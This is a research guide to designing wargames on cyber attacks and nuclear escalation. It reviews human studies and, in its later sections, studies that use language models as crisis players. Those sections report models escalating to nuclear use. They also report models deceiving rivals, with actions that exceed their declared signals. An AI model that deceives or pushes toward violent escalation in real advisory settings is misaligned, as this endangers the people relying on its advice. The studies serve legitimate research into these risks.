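Before anyone discusses inject 4, each player writes down which official can order a shutdown. These answers provide the count that the ministry decided on when it chose its question. If players later agree on a name, their notes will show whether they knew it beforehand or worked it out together.

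The three versions of inject 5 should each contain good and bad news, so that no group feels punished for its choice. If the players shut the agent down, the intruder is out, but 60 urgent orders are waiting and the clerks have no list of suppliers' telephone numbers. If they restrict it, the engineer has locked the stolen account and clerks approve every delivery by hand, but the clerks have already approved three wrong deliveries because they checked them against the altered records. If they leave it running, the cyber agency has learned that the intruder is mainly interested in one brigade, but two more shipments have disappeared.

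Inject 6 changes the problem from a takeover to corrupted data. Players who thought they had ended the crisis by locking out the intruder now have to work out which orders from a nine-day period were genuine. A technical reviewer should check that the ministry has no older backup, because a well-informed player will ask for one and could use it to identify the false orders.

The designers should avoid adding an inject that reveals the culprit. The ministry wants to know who can act and on what information, and most groups would drop that question to discuss retaliation once they knew the culprit. To test later whether better attribution would help, the ministry can hold a fourth run that changes only inject 3, so that it names the hostile state with high confidence. If that group takes just as long to decide who may shut down the agent, the delay probably has little to do with not knowing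 who the intruder is.

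## Building a scenario in which cyber attacks lead to escalation

The ministry's organisers left out the culprit's name so that players would not discuss retaliation. Organisers who study escalation want that discussion, but a script can easily produce it by accident. If every briefing is worse than the last, almost any group will end up using force, and the notes will mostly reflect the script. Designers therefore need a specific hypothesis about how a cyber attack might lead to a wider conflict, and should know what players would do differently if it were wrong.

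The fear that hacking could start a nuclear war dates back at least to the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into an American military computer and nearly causes one. According to *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), the film inspired President Reagan to order a review of digital weaknesses in American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States has nonetheless devoted over $77 billion since 2017 to replacing old analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems. Researchers have no large set of attacks on NC3 to study, so both fears and reassurances about such attacks rest mainly on argument.

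The case studies, experiments and wargames that Schneider and colleagues review contain little or no evidence that cyber operations make a crisis more violent. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber attacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results with confidence, were hindered by secrecy rules, and had too few experts. He expects AI agents mainly to relieve the shortage of experts. If he is right, exercise designers can give an attacker many more simultaneous operations than past cases would justify, but they should not assume that the attacker knows what those operations will do.

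### Five routes from a cyber attack to a wider conflict

If leaders believe that an enemy can disable their nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) and cut them off from their nuclear weapons, they may fire while they still can. They may instead put the weapons on alert, give lower commanders the authority to launch them (predelegation), or rely on an automated system such as the Soviet "dead hand". Each of these alternatives increases the risk of accidental launch.

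Confidence can also lead a state to escalate. If a state has a hidden exploit against its rival's NC3, meaning a way to use a flaw in the network to disrupt or control it, it may think it can attack safely. It also has a reason to hurry, because the rival could repair the flaw at any time. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay described this temptation in 2017.

The earlier calculation with states A and B shows why the degree of confidence matters. If A strikes first and cuts off B's submarines, it loses 30. If the attempt to cut them off fails, the submarines fire back and A loses 95. Let *q* be the probability that the exploit works, and *p* the probability that B is about to strike. A's expected loss is then 30*q* + 95(1 − *q*) if it strikes first and 100*p* if it waits.

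| Probability that the exploit works | A's average loss if it strikes first | A gains by striking when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36.5 | 36.5% |
| 70% | 49.5 | 49.5% |
| 50% | 62.5 | 62.5% |
| 20% | 82 | 82% |

Suppose A puts *p* at 50 per cent and believes the exploit is 90 per cent reliable. A strikes because it expects to lose 36.5 by striking and 50 by waiting. If the exploit works only half the time, A's expected loss from striking is actually 62.5, and it should have waited.

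A state may also blame the wrong attacker. Suppose someone has disabled a power company, and analysts at first consider state B and a criminal gang equally likely culprits. They then find a tool that B uses in 90 per cent of its attacks and that the gang would copy in 20 per cent. The probability that B did it rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. If the gang would copy the tool in 60 per cent of its attacks, the same discovery raises the probability only to 60 per cent. Leaders who learn that the attackers used B's tool but don't ask how easy it is to copy may retaliate against an innocent state.

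A sudden gap in capability could lead to a preventive attack, which is intended to stop a rival from using an advantage later, even if the rival has not attacked anyone. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that explores when competitors in AI might use cyber attacks or military force to slow each other's progress, and how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take.

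Decisions may come too fast for people to check. One side's automated warning system might misread a cyber attack as preparation for a strike and recommend a response, and the other side's system might then react to that response. Some writers call this a "flash war". The four worlds that the Institute for Security and Technology wrote for its Washington exercise differ in how far the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) allows this to happen.

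An exercise can provide evidence for a route to escalation only if players could have acted differently and the designers can rule out the obvious alternative explanations.

| Route | What the designers need | What players would have to do | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for one's own NC3 | Some groups learn of a weakness, and others learn that there is none | Strike first, go on alert or delegate launch authority more often because of the weakness | The rival is visibly preparing nuclear weapons |
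| Confidence in an exploit | Some groups have an exploit, and others do not | Use it, and add attacks that the other groups avoid | The briefing promised that it would work |
| Wrong attribution | A true culprit known to the control staff, and misleading evidence | Attack an innocent state that they would have spared if they had known the truth | They already wanted to attack that state |
| Gap in capability | The rival moves ahead without attacking anyone | Attack or sabotage the rival to remove its lead | Earlier hostility in the script |
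| Decisions too fast to check | A real time limit and automated advice that is sometimes wrong | Follow bad advice that groups with more time reject | They don't understand the advice |

Comparison groups make the exercise expensive. Without them, an exploratory exercise with one script can show that players sometimes follow a particular route to escalation, but not that the cyber attack caused them to follow it.

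### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider and colleagues compared fear and confidence directly in a wargame with 115 teams. They ran it in 12 sessions, online and at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford University, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Of the 580 players, 71 per cent were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts, and 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts.

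Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". Its neighbour, "Other State", had equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In scenario 1, Other State stirs up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State, declares that it now rules the region, and says it will protect its territory by any means, including nuclear ones. In scenario 2, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The two scenarios together took about three hours. A team's actions in scenario 1 did not affect scenario 2.

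The organisers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions: an exploit, a vulnerability, both, or neither. Every team received two handouts, one about the rival's NC3 and one about its own. A team with an exploit read that it had a new way into Other State's NC3, with "a high probability of success", and that using it would stop Other State from launching nuclear attacks for an undetermined time. The attack would be fairly covert, but Other State might eventually trace it, and nobody knew how long the access would last. A team with a vulnerability read that Other State had an exploit against Our State, described in almost the same terms, and that it was unclear how to reduce the danger.

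Teams wrote a response plan for each scenario. They described their strategy, chose from 16 listed actions and stated how they wanted the crisis to end. The main measures were whether a team used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, predelegated or automated their launch, or planned counterforce attacks (attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces). After each scenario, every player filled in a survey about the reasons for the team's choices.

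No team used nuclear weapons in scenario 1, but in scenario 2, 9 per cent of teams used them and 81 per cent put nuclear forces on alert. The results varied with the condition.

| Condition | On nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Attacked the rival's NC3, scenario 1 | Attacked the rival's NC3, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
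| Vulnerability only | 28% | Not given an exploit | Just over 30%, together with the next group | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given an exploit | See above | 0% |

No team with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and in scenario 2 these teams were the least likely to go on alert. If fear were the main danger, they should have been the quickest to turn to nuclear weapons. In surveys, 60 per cent of their players in scenario 1 and 48 per cent in scenario 2 said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. The earlier calculation left out the possibility that weapons might fail, because it assumed that a state that decides to strike first can do so.

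Teams with an exploit mostly used it against the rival's nuclear forces. In scenario 2, 43 teams described a counterforce plan in writing. Twenty relied on a cyber attack against NC3, and 19 combined such an attack with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Only four planned counterforce attacks without one, and the organisers had given none of those four an exploit. Players considered the exploit less escalatory than open force because it was hard to see and perhaps deniable. Their own vulnerability restrained some teams in scenario 1 but hardly any in scenario 2.

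If the 115 teams were spread evenly, each condition had about 29, so roughly six exploit-only teams and three teams with both used nuclear weapons. That difference of three could easily be luck. The evidence that having an exploit matters is stronger. If the exploit made no difference and half the teams had one, the chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have one is 0.5^9, or about 1 in 500. The alert figures for scenario 1 are weaker evidence, since they differ by only about seven teams between the two halves of the sample.

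The vulnerability also led some teams to plan to predelegate or automate the launch of nuclear weapons, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability did this in scenario 1, before any invasion. It told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, which meant that a cyber attack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war. The team planned to inform Other State of this order.

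Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability, and that this confidence was probably excessive. The best evidence that it was excessive comes from the teams that had no exploit. According to their handout, they had no access to Other State's NC3, but in scenario 2 over 30 per cent of them still planned to attack it, and many made the attack central to their plans. Some teams with a vulnerability were similarly optimistic and planned to patch a flaw that, according to their briefing, they could not locate.

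The evidence of overconfidence is less clear for teams that had an exploit. They had read in their handout that it would probably succeed, so relying on it was reasonable. The exploit handout also gave the probability of success as a fact, while the vulnerability handout gave it as Other State's judgement, described in an intelligence report. A cautious player could therefore discount the second claim more. And since no referee decided whether an exploit had worked, the game could not show that anyone's confidence was misplaced. Schneider and colleagues did not expect the result and recommend testing other descriptions of the exploit.

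They acknowledge other limits. They deliberately described a worst case. An exploit this powerful is unlikely to exist unless a state has highly centralised NC3 with few backups. Each team made a single move and faced no opponent, so nobody had to deal with a rival's reaction, though many teams wrote conditional plans ("if they do this, we will do that"), which suggests they were thinking ahead. The two states were exactly equal, and the results might differ between unequal ones. The mix of players also makes it unclear how experts differ from others.

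Playing in groups may have restrained some individuals. One player reported that the team "overruled and impeached" its head of government for pushing to use the nuclear arsenal. A survey sent to individuals would have recorded that person's choice as a nuclear strike. Surveys also hold attention less well. In a comparison between an online version of the game and an identical survey, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of survey respondents.

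The finding implies that governments that protect NC3 can give a rival less reason to strike, as well as keep attackers out. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative links, so that a rival can't be sure an exploit will work. In the calculation above, reducing A's confidence from 90 to 50 per cent raises its break-even point for striking from 36.5 to 62.5 per cent.

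### Not knowing how much AI the rival uses

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a smaller experiment from early 2023, in which 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green State. Green State has a treaty with the small Orange State, and Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival, disputes a sea area with Orange State. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, in separate rooms, and gave everyone the same account of the crisis and the military balance. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI differed. One group knew how far Purple State had built AI into its armed forces and government, and the other did not.

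The players believed Purple State was reacting to them, but the designers had scripted all its moves. CSIS calls this a 1.5-sided game. The format keeps conditions comparable while still making players think about an opponent's reply. The crisis worsened over three rounds.

| Round | Purple State's scripted action | What players chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts a crisis with Orange State | Three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military or economic options, each graded from 1 (low escalation) to 6 (high) |
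| 2 | Fires missiles at a naval base and an airfield, killing up to 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State advisers | A military response, and which part of Purple State's military network to attack |
| 3 | Attacks both countries' bases, early-warning radars and intelligence satellites with conventional weapons, and threatens nuclear use | Another military response and target |

In round 1, players in the two conditions did not differ significantly in the kinds of options they chose or in the average grade. In the later rounds, they did not differ significantly in the targets they chose or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Players who knew about Purple State's AI preferred to attack its decision-making, hoping to slow the crisis down, while the others preferred to attack its weapons. With so few players, this difference could be due to chance.

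The one significant difference came in round 3. Players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes to control escalation, while those who did not know chose a more aggressive response, though still without nuclear weapons. This second group argued that hitting hard would end the crisis sooner, and CSIS thinks they meant the stronger attack to make up for what they did not know. It warns that states might test a rival in this way to reduce their uncertainty.

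That result needs confirmation. CSIS describes at least six statistical comparisons. If AI made no difference and each comparison had the usual 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 per cent. The players in each room also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

The same caution applies to the grades in round 1. Players who knew about the AI chose ten options at the lowest grade, compared with four among players who did not know. At grade 3, they chose 14 options, compared with 23 among those who did not know. CSIS suggests that players who knew trusted Purple State's AI to notice gentle signals, while the others were probing for information. This idea is worth exploring in a later game, but the pattern appeared in particular grades after the comparison of averages had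 found no difference.

CSIS draws a broader conclusion than its design allows when it says that AI will not fundamentally change strategy. The organisers varied what players knew about the rival's AI but did not compare a crisis with AI to one without it, and 29 players are too few to rule out a moderate effect. CSIS calls for more players, including more from outside the United States, and for conditions in which the rival has more AI or none.

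The discussions provide some evidence about decisions made too fast to check. Players wanted more surveillance aircraft and satellites watching Purple State, but worried that its automated warning systems might mistake this for preparation for war. In both conditions they looked for ways to slow the crisis down and talk directly to Purple State's leaders, but they had time to do so. The designers did not make anyone choose within minutes between an algorithm's advice and their own doubts, so this route to escalation remains largely untested.

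Uncertainty restrained players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* and made them more aggressive in *Algorithmic Stability*, but the players were uncertain about different things. Those in the first experiment held back because they doubted their own weapons, while those in the second trusted their own forces but attacked harder when they did not understand the enemy's. A designer could test whether this difference explains the results by giving some groups an uncertain report about their own NC3 and others an equally uncertain report about the rival's.

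### Exploratory exercises on capability gaps and attribution

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario combines a gap in capability with an exploit that is about to disappear. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's report, describes the six sessions RAND ran in 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has LING MAO, an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws. As LING MAO starts work, the United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyber attacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers serious disruption just before a typhoon.

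Many players were willing to escalate. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access before it was lost, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a permanent shift in the balance of power more than a temporary setback.

One would expect this if a closing window pushes states to act, but in the script China had also gained a new capability and was the leading suspect in a wave of attacks. To separate the effect of the closing window from that of these other provocations, RAND could run a version in which the United States loses its access and nobody attacks anything. In that version, some of the proposed "countermeasures" would have started the hostilities, since China would only have repaired its own software.

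The players never learned whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI system outside its operators' control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion. This uncertainty makes for a good discussion, but no group could blame the wrong attacker because the script had no right answer.

In Two Moonshots, both powers are racing to build AGI and neither has attacked the other. Predd and colleagues found that players who had read the same briefing disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would considered more aggressive measures, including some that could make a crisis more dangerous. Players who worried more about the safety of AGI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Organisers could ask players before the game whether they expect the first country to gain a lasting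 advantage, then check whether their answers predict what they recommend.

Attribution was the harder problem in the seven Societal Warfare games, which RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. Arnold, Smith and colleagues blame the players' slowness on the campaign's mixture of genuine protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attacks. The players also judged that the Chinese messages worked because the public already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. If that is right, naming China would not end the unrest. A president who expected it to might then decide that a stronger response was needed.

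RAND's players found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough. A group that runs out of moderate options may escalate without deciding that escalation is wise, so designers should check that players have a range of options between a diplomatic protest and a military attack.

### The congressional game of July 2026

Players also had to weigh the risk of escalation in the exercise in which an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. Members of Congress took part, including the Republican Michael McCaul and the Democrat Shri Thanedar. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, the opening briefing did not say whether China's manoeuvres around Taiwan in the summer of 2027 were coercion, a blockade or preparation for an invasion. Some of the suspected Chinese intrusions caused immediate disruption, while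 others seemed intended to preserve access for later. The players had to decide which networks to defend, how closely to work with the companies that own them, and whether sending American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

A good way to build such a scenario is to include an intruder who has gained access to a system but not yet used it. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, has spent years gaining entry to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. If players discover such an intruder during a crisis, they cannot tell whether China is holding the access in reserve or starting an attack. If they remove the intruder, China may realize they have found it, which would give China a reason to use any other access soon.

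The designers assumed a capable adversary. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the announcement of the event, says that the exercise would examine what happens if China obtains AI as powerful as Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding weaknesses in software. McCaul told the players that China was three to five months behind. Three days later, in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he said that China was "no longer months behind us". The designers also assumed that China's intentions were more hostile than American intelligence agencies believed. Earlier in the year, the agencies had judged that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

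After the opening remarks, the organisers asked reporters to leave so that the players could speak candidly. This probably improved the discussion but makes the results harder to judge. In its account, CSIS explains that a second agent helped Red Kraken by predicting the Americans' moves, but does not report what the members decided about sending forces. It measures China's success mainly by how much time the port delays gained. The game therefore provides some evidence about how an attacker could slow American mobilisation, but almost none about whether cyber attacks make American politicians escalate. CSIS recommends that government exercises vary the warning time, the order of the attacks, the cooperation of companies and the risk of escalation.

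A cyber campaign could also deliberately stay below the level of war. *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the organisers of another exercise want Washington to prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open military conflict. A measure that only counts wars would miss such a campaign.

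### Scoring escalation turn by turn

The organisers can instead score every turn by the most serious act that a group orders during it. The following scale is invented, but it covers the kinds of action that appear in these exercises.

| Score | Most serious act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hostile act | Repairs its networks and asks for talks |
| 1 | Diplomatic or economic pressure | Names a culprit and imposes sanctions |
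| 2 | Cyber attack with temporary effects | Blocks a port's booking system for a day |
| 3 | Show of force | Mobilises troops or sends warships |
| 4 | Limited attack that kills people or does lasting damage, by any means | Sinks a patrol boat, or wrecks a power station through its control system |
| 5 | Large conventional attack | Bombs air bases across the country |
| 6 | Nuclear use | Fires one or more nuclear weapons |

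*Hacking Nuclear Stability* shows why a single escalation score is not enough. A temporary cyber attack on NC3 scores only 2, lower than sending a warship, although it could be much more dangerous. The coders who assign the scores should therefore add a letter for each act that affects nuclear stability: C for an attack on the rival's NC3 or nuclear forces, A for a nuclear alert, and D for delegated or automated launch. A letter stays in the record until the group cancels the order or ends the attack.

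Two coders should score the written orders separately, without knowing each group's condition. Otherwise, a coder who expects exploits to be dangerous may read an ambiguous order from a group with an exploit as more aggressive. A phrase like "we use our exploit" would reveal the condition, so an assistant can change it to "cyber attack on the rival's NC3" before the coders see it. After scoring, the coders can guess each group's condition. If they are right much more often than chance, the conditions were not hidden well enough.

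The coders also need a rule for actions that players discuss but don't order. If the group rejects a proposed air strike, the coders should leave it out of the score but record it in their notes. A conditional order, such as "if they attack our satellites, bomb the launch site", counts only once the condition is met. The same rules work when the player is a language model, which may write far more threats than orders.

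CSIS instead had its players rate the chance that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation, on a scale from no risk to a large nuclear attack on civilians. These ratings are useful as a record of what players believed, but a player who has just recommended a strike has a reason to call it safe. Coders can score what the player did, and the organisers can compare that score with the player's own rating.

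In an invented game with four turns, two groups play state A. Only Group 1 has an exploit against B's NC3. The control staff play B from a script, and the coders score B's moves too.

| Turn | B's scripted move | Group 1's orders | Group 2's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disables A's largest port for a day (2) | Accuses B and imposes sanctions (1) | Disables one of B's ports for a day (2) |
| 2 | Sends warships to a disputed island (3) | Sends its own fleet (3) | Sends its own fleet (3) |
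| 3 | Sinks a patrol boat, killing 12 sailors (4) | Cuts off B's NC3, bombs its air bases and puts nuclear forces on alert (5, C, A) | Sinks the ship responsible (4) |
| 4 | Ends its attacks and offers a ceasefire (0) | Accepts, restores B's NC3, and keeps the sanctions and the alert (1, A) | Accepts but imposes sanctions (1) |

Both groups end with a ceasefire, so an organiser who records only the final outcome would report no difference. The average scores are also the same, because each group's scores add up to 10. The average is also hard to interpret, because nobody can say whether the step from sanctions to a brief cyber attack is as large as the step from one sunk ship to a bombing campaign. The highest score is more informative, at 5 against 4. The letters show the main difference, which is that B could not communicate with its nuclear forces for one turn while A was bombing it.

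Subtracting B's score from each group's score shows how the groups responded to provocation. Group 1's results are −1, 0, +1 and +1, so it began more mildly than B and later went further. Group 2's are 0, 0, 0 and +1, so it matched B for three turns and then went further. The subtraction matters because a scripted adversary's escalation raises every group's score, so the raw scores partly measure the script. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, for example, nuclear alerts rose from 33 per cent of teams in scenario 1 to 81 per cent in scenario 2, after Other State had invaded and mobilised its own nuclear forces.

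Because B follows a script, it offers a ceasefire in turn 4 whatever A has done. A real government that had just lost contact with its nuclear forces might have done something much worse, so the calm ending does not show whether Group 1's gamble was safe. The organisers could ask experts on B who have not seen the script to write down how B would probably have replied to each group's third turn.

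Scoring every turn also helps when final outcomes are rare. If Schneider and colleagues had recorded only nuclear use, every team in scenario 1 would have had the same result. They would have missed that 45 per cent of exploit-only teams attacked the rival's NC3 and that one team had told its commanders to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons. Organisers also need many more games to detect a difference in a final outcome that occurs in 9 per cent of games than in an act that occurs in half of them. In the invented game, Group 1 would need a record of each turn to remember that its nuclear forces are still on alert after the ceasefire.

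## Using AI models as players

A game that compares several groups needs many players. The wargame about attacks on nuclear command systems took 580 people and 12 sessions to fill four conditions. Language models can play both sides of a crisis without human players. League and Dawson work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they expect games played by language models to produce hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human games.

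Organisers use AI players for two purposes. They can use a model in place of human leaders, which lets them run a game about human decisions many times. They can also test the model itself, because leaders may one day ask the same system for advice. A model that recommends nuclear strikes far more readily than a general would is a poor substitute for human players, but anyone considering consulting it needs to know about that tendency.

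### How an AI player takes a turn

A language model reads and writes text, so the whole game has to be presented to it in writing. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program that runs such games. On each turn, it sends every player a prompt with the history of the game so far, a short description of the person to play, and a question about what that person does next. Neither side sees the other's plan. Another model acts as referee and is instructed to combine both plans into a story of what happens over a given period, such as the next month. Real crises include events that no leader ordered, such as riots, and Hogan and Brennen got the referee to invent these by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to its instructions. Snow Globe then adds the story to the history and begins the next turn. At its worst, the referee repeats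 itself from turn to turn or makes up plans that no player proposed.

Other designers give the player a menu of actions. A menu lets a program apply a fixed effect for each action, such as adding a point to a country's military strength. But listing a nuclear strike may introduce the idea to a player that would not have raised it.

An AI player's only record of earlier turns is what the program puts in its prompt, so the designers decide what that record includes. The same prompt can lead to different games because the model picks words partly at random. Hogan and Brennen ran a dispute between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. "Doves" were instructed to avoid war at all costs, while "hawks" could pursue their national aim even if it meant starting a war. Armed conflict broke out in one of 20 runs between two doves, four between a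 dove and a hawk, and 14 between two hawks. The difference is large, but the hawks' instructions explicitly allowed them to start a war. Hogan and Brennen also warn against trusting the raw probabilities.

### The studies of 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study. In each run, a single model played eight invented nations, which interacted over 14 one-day turns. Each turn, a nation could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The models were not told that this was a simulation. The study ran each of five models ten times in each of three opening situations, for a total of 150 runs.

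Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Among the models prepared for public use, GPT-3.5 escalated the most, often in sudden jumps. In the neutral scenario, which began without any prior attack, its average score rose from about 10 to 26. Most models rarely took violent actions in that scenario.

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear, share of all actions | Nuclear, share of all actions |
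|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It ended one justification for a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." That training apparently made a great difference to the model's behavior, but the base model also follows instructions badly, so some of its attacks may have been nearly random.

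The neutral opening was also not entirely neutral, because each nation had a written history and goals, and some nations wanted to overturn the existing order.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared AI players with people by giving the same game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. In the scenario, set in 2026, an American aircraft carrier group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the players set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they plan what to do after the weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. For each version of the experiment, a model played 80 games and wrote the conversation of a whole six-person team by itself.

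GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. By this count, the more capable models resembled the experts less. "About as often" means that a statistical test found no significant difference, and with only 48 human teams, a test can fairly easily miss one. The models were sometimes less aggressive than the experts, being more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

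The conversations are a bigger concern for anyone who wants models to stand in for a cabinet, because the players kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices. In Snow Globe, the descriptions did change the outcome, probably because they specified each leader's goals and which risks to accept, rather than just a type of person, such as "pacifist".

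### Payne's nuclear crises

The models in those studies are all far behind the best available now. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used three newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21.

The two sides loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a very large one. Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline, although play stopped after 40 turns. One of these involved an alliance whose members doubted their leader, and the other two were contests between a rising and a declining power. The other four scenarios each had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. They involved a race for minerals, the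 fear of a first strike, a threat to overthrow the government and a military standoff.

On every turn, a player assessed the situation and then forecast the rival's next move. It then issued a signal declaring what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, and the players saw them described in words, without numbers. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. Each player's prompt included the rival's last five signals and actions, along with a longer record of serious deceptions that faded by about 15 per cent a turn. Actions at the nuclear levels also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew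 that the action was accidental.

Payne measured bluffing by comparing each model's signals with its actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of conflict, but exceeded them 70 per cent of the time in the middle of the range, which includes nuclear threats and first use. GPT-5.2's actions usually matched its signals. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against the other models, which came to exploit its restraint. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it held back for most of the game, then ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

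Newer models can evidently sustain a long contest, track a rival's reputation and exploit their own. The 2024 studies did little to test these abilities. It is unclear whether newer models are also more violent, because Payne's game differs from the earlier ones in almost every respect, and many of those differences could also explain the different results.

The study is best known for reporting that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose "Limited Nuclear Use" or a higher step on the list. GPT-5.2's game against itself was the exception. Two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy cities, so the count could include a game in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

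The length of the games matters more. In the 580-player wargame, 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons in the more severe scenario, but each team made only one decision. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players deciding on each turn, which makes about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried a 9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.91^31, or about 95 per cent. The two percentages therefore cannot be compared directly, although this calculation does not show that the models were as cautious as people, because decisions in a real game depend on one another.

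Payne is struck that no model in 21 games chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 available actions. The mildest action they chose, sending all forces back to where they started, made up 6.9 per cent of actions. Opponents rarely backed down in response to nuclear threats and attacks. They did so after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions, including signals, and after 18 per cent of those at the level of tactical use or above. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's summary for general readers, gives the 25 per cent figure for tactical use instead.

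The rules partly explain this behavior. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and the game ended once a side was five points ahead. Players could see the territory changes, and GPT-5.2 described territory as "the only victory metric". Making a concession therefore helped the opponent win. In the first-strike scenario, players were also told that success required "decisive nuclear action". Human players who wanted to win might have behaved similarly.

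But the rules cannot fully explain how far the games escalated. In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated to threats against cities and ended in 16 turns.

### Ways out, until one side had a goal

After reading work by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, League and Dawson expected their own AI players to escalate. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a military crisis over an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute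 on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were soon launched.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from anything in the model. The earlier studies fit this idea. Payne's players had territory to win, Rivera's nations had written ambitions, and Snow Globe's leaders fought far more often when their instructions put a national aim above peace.

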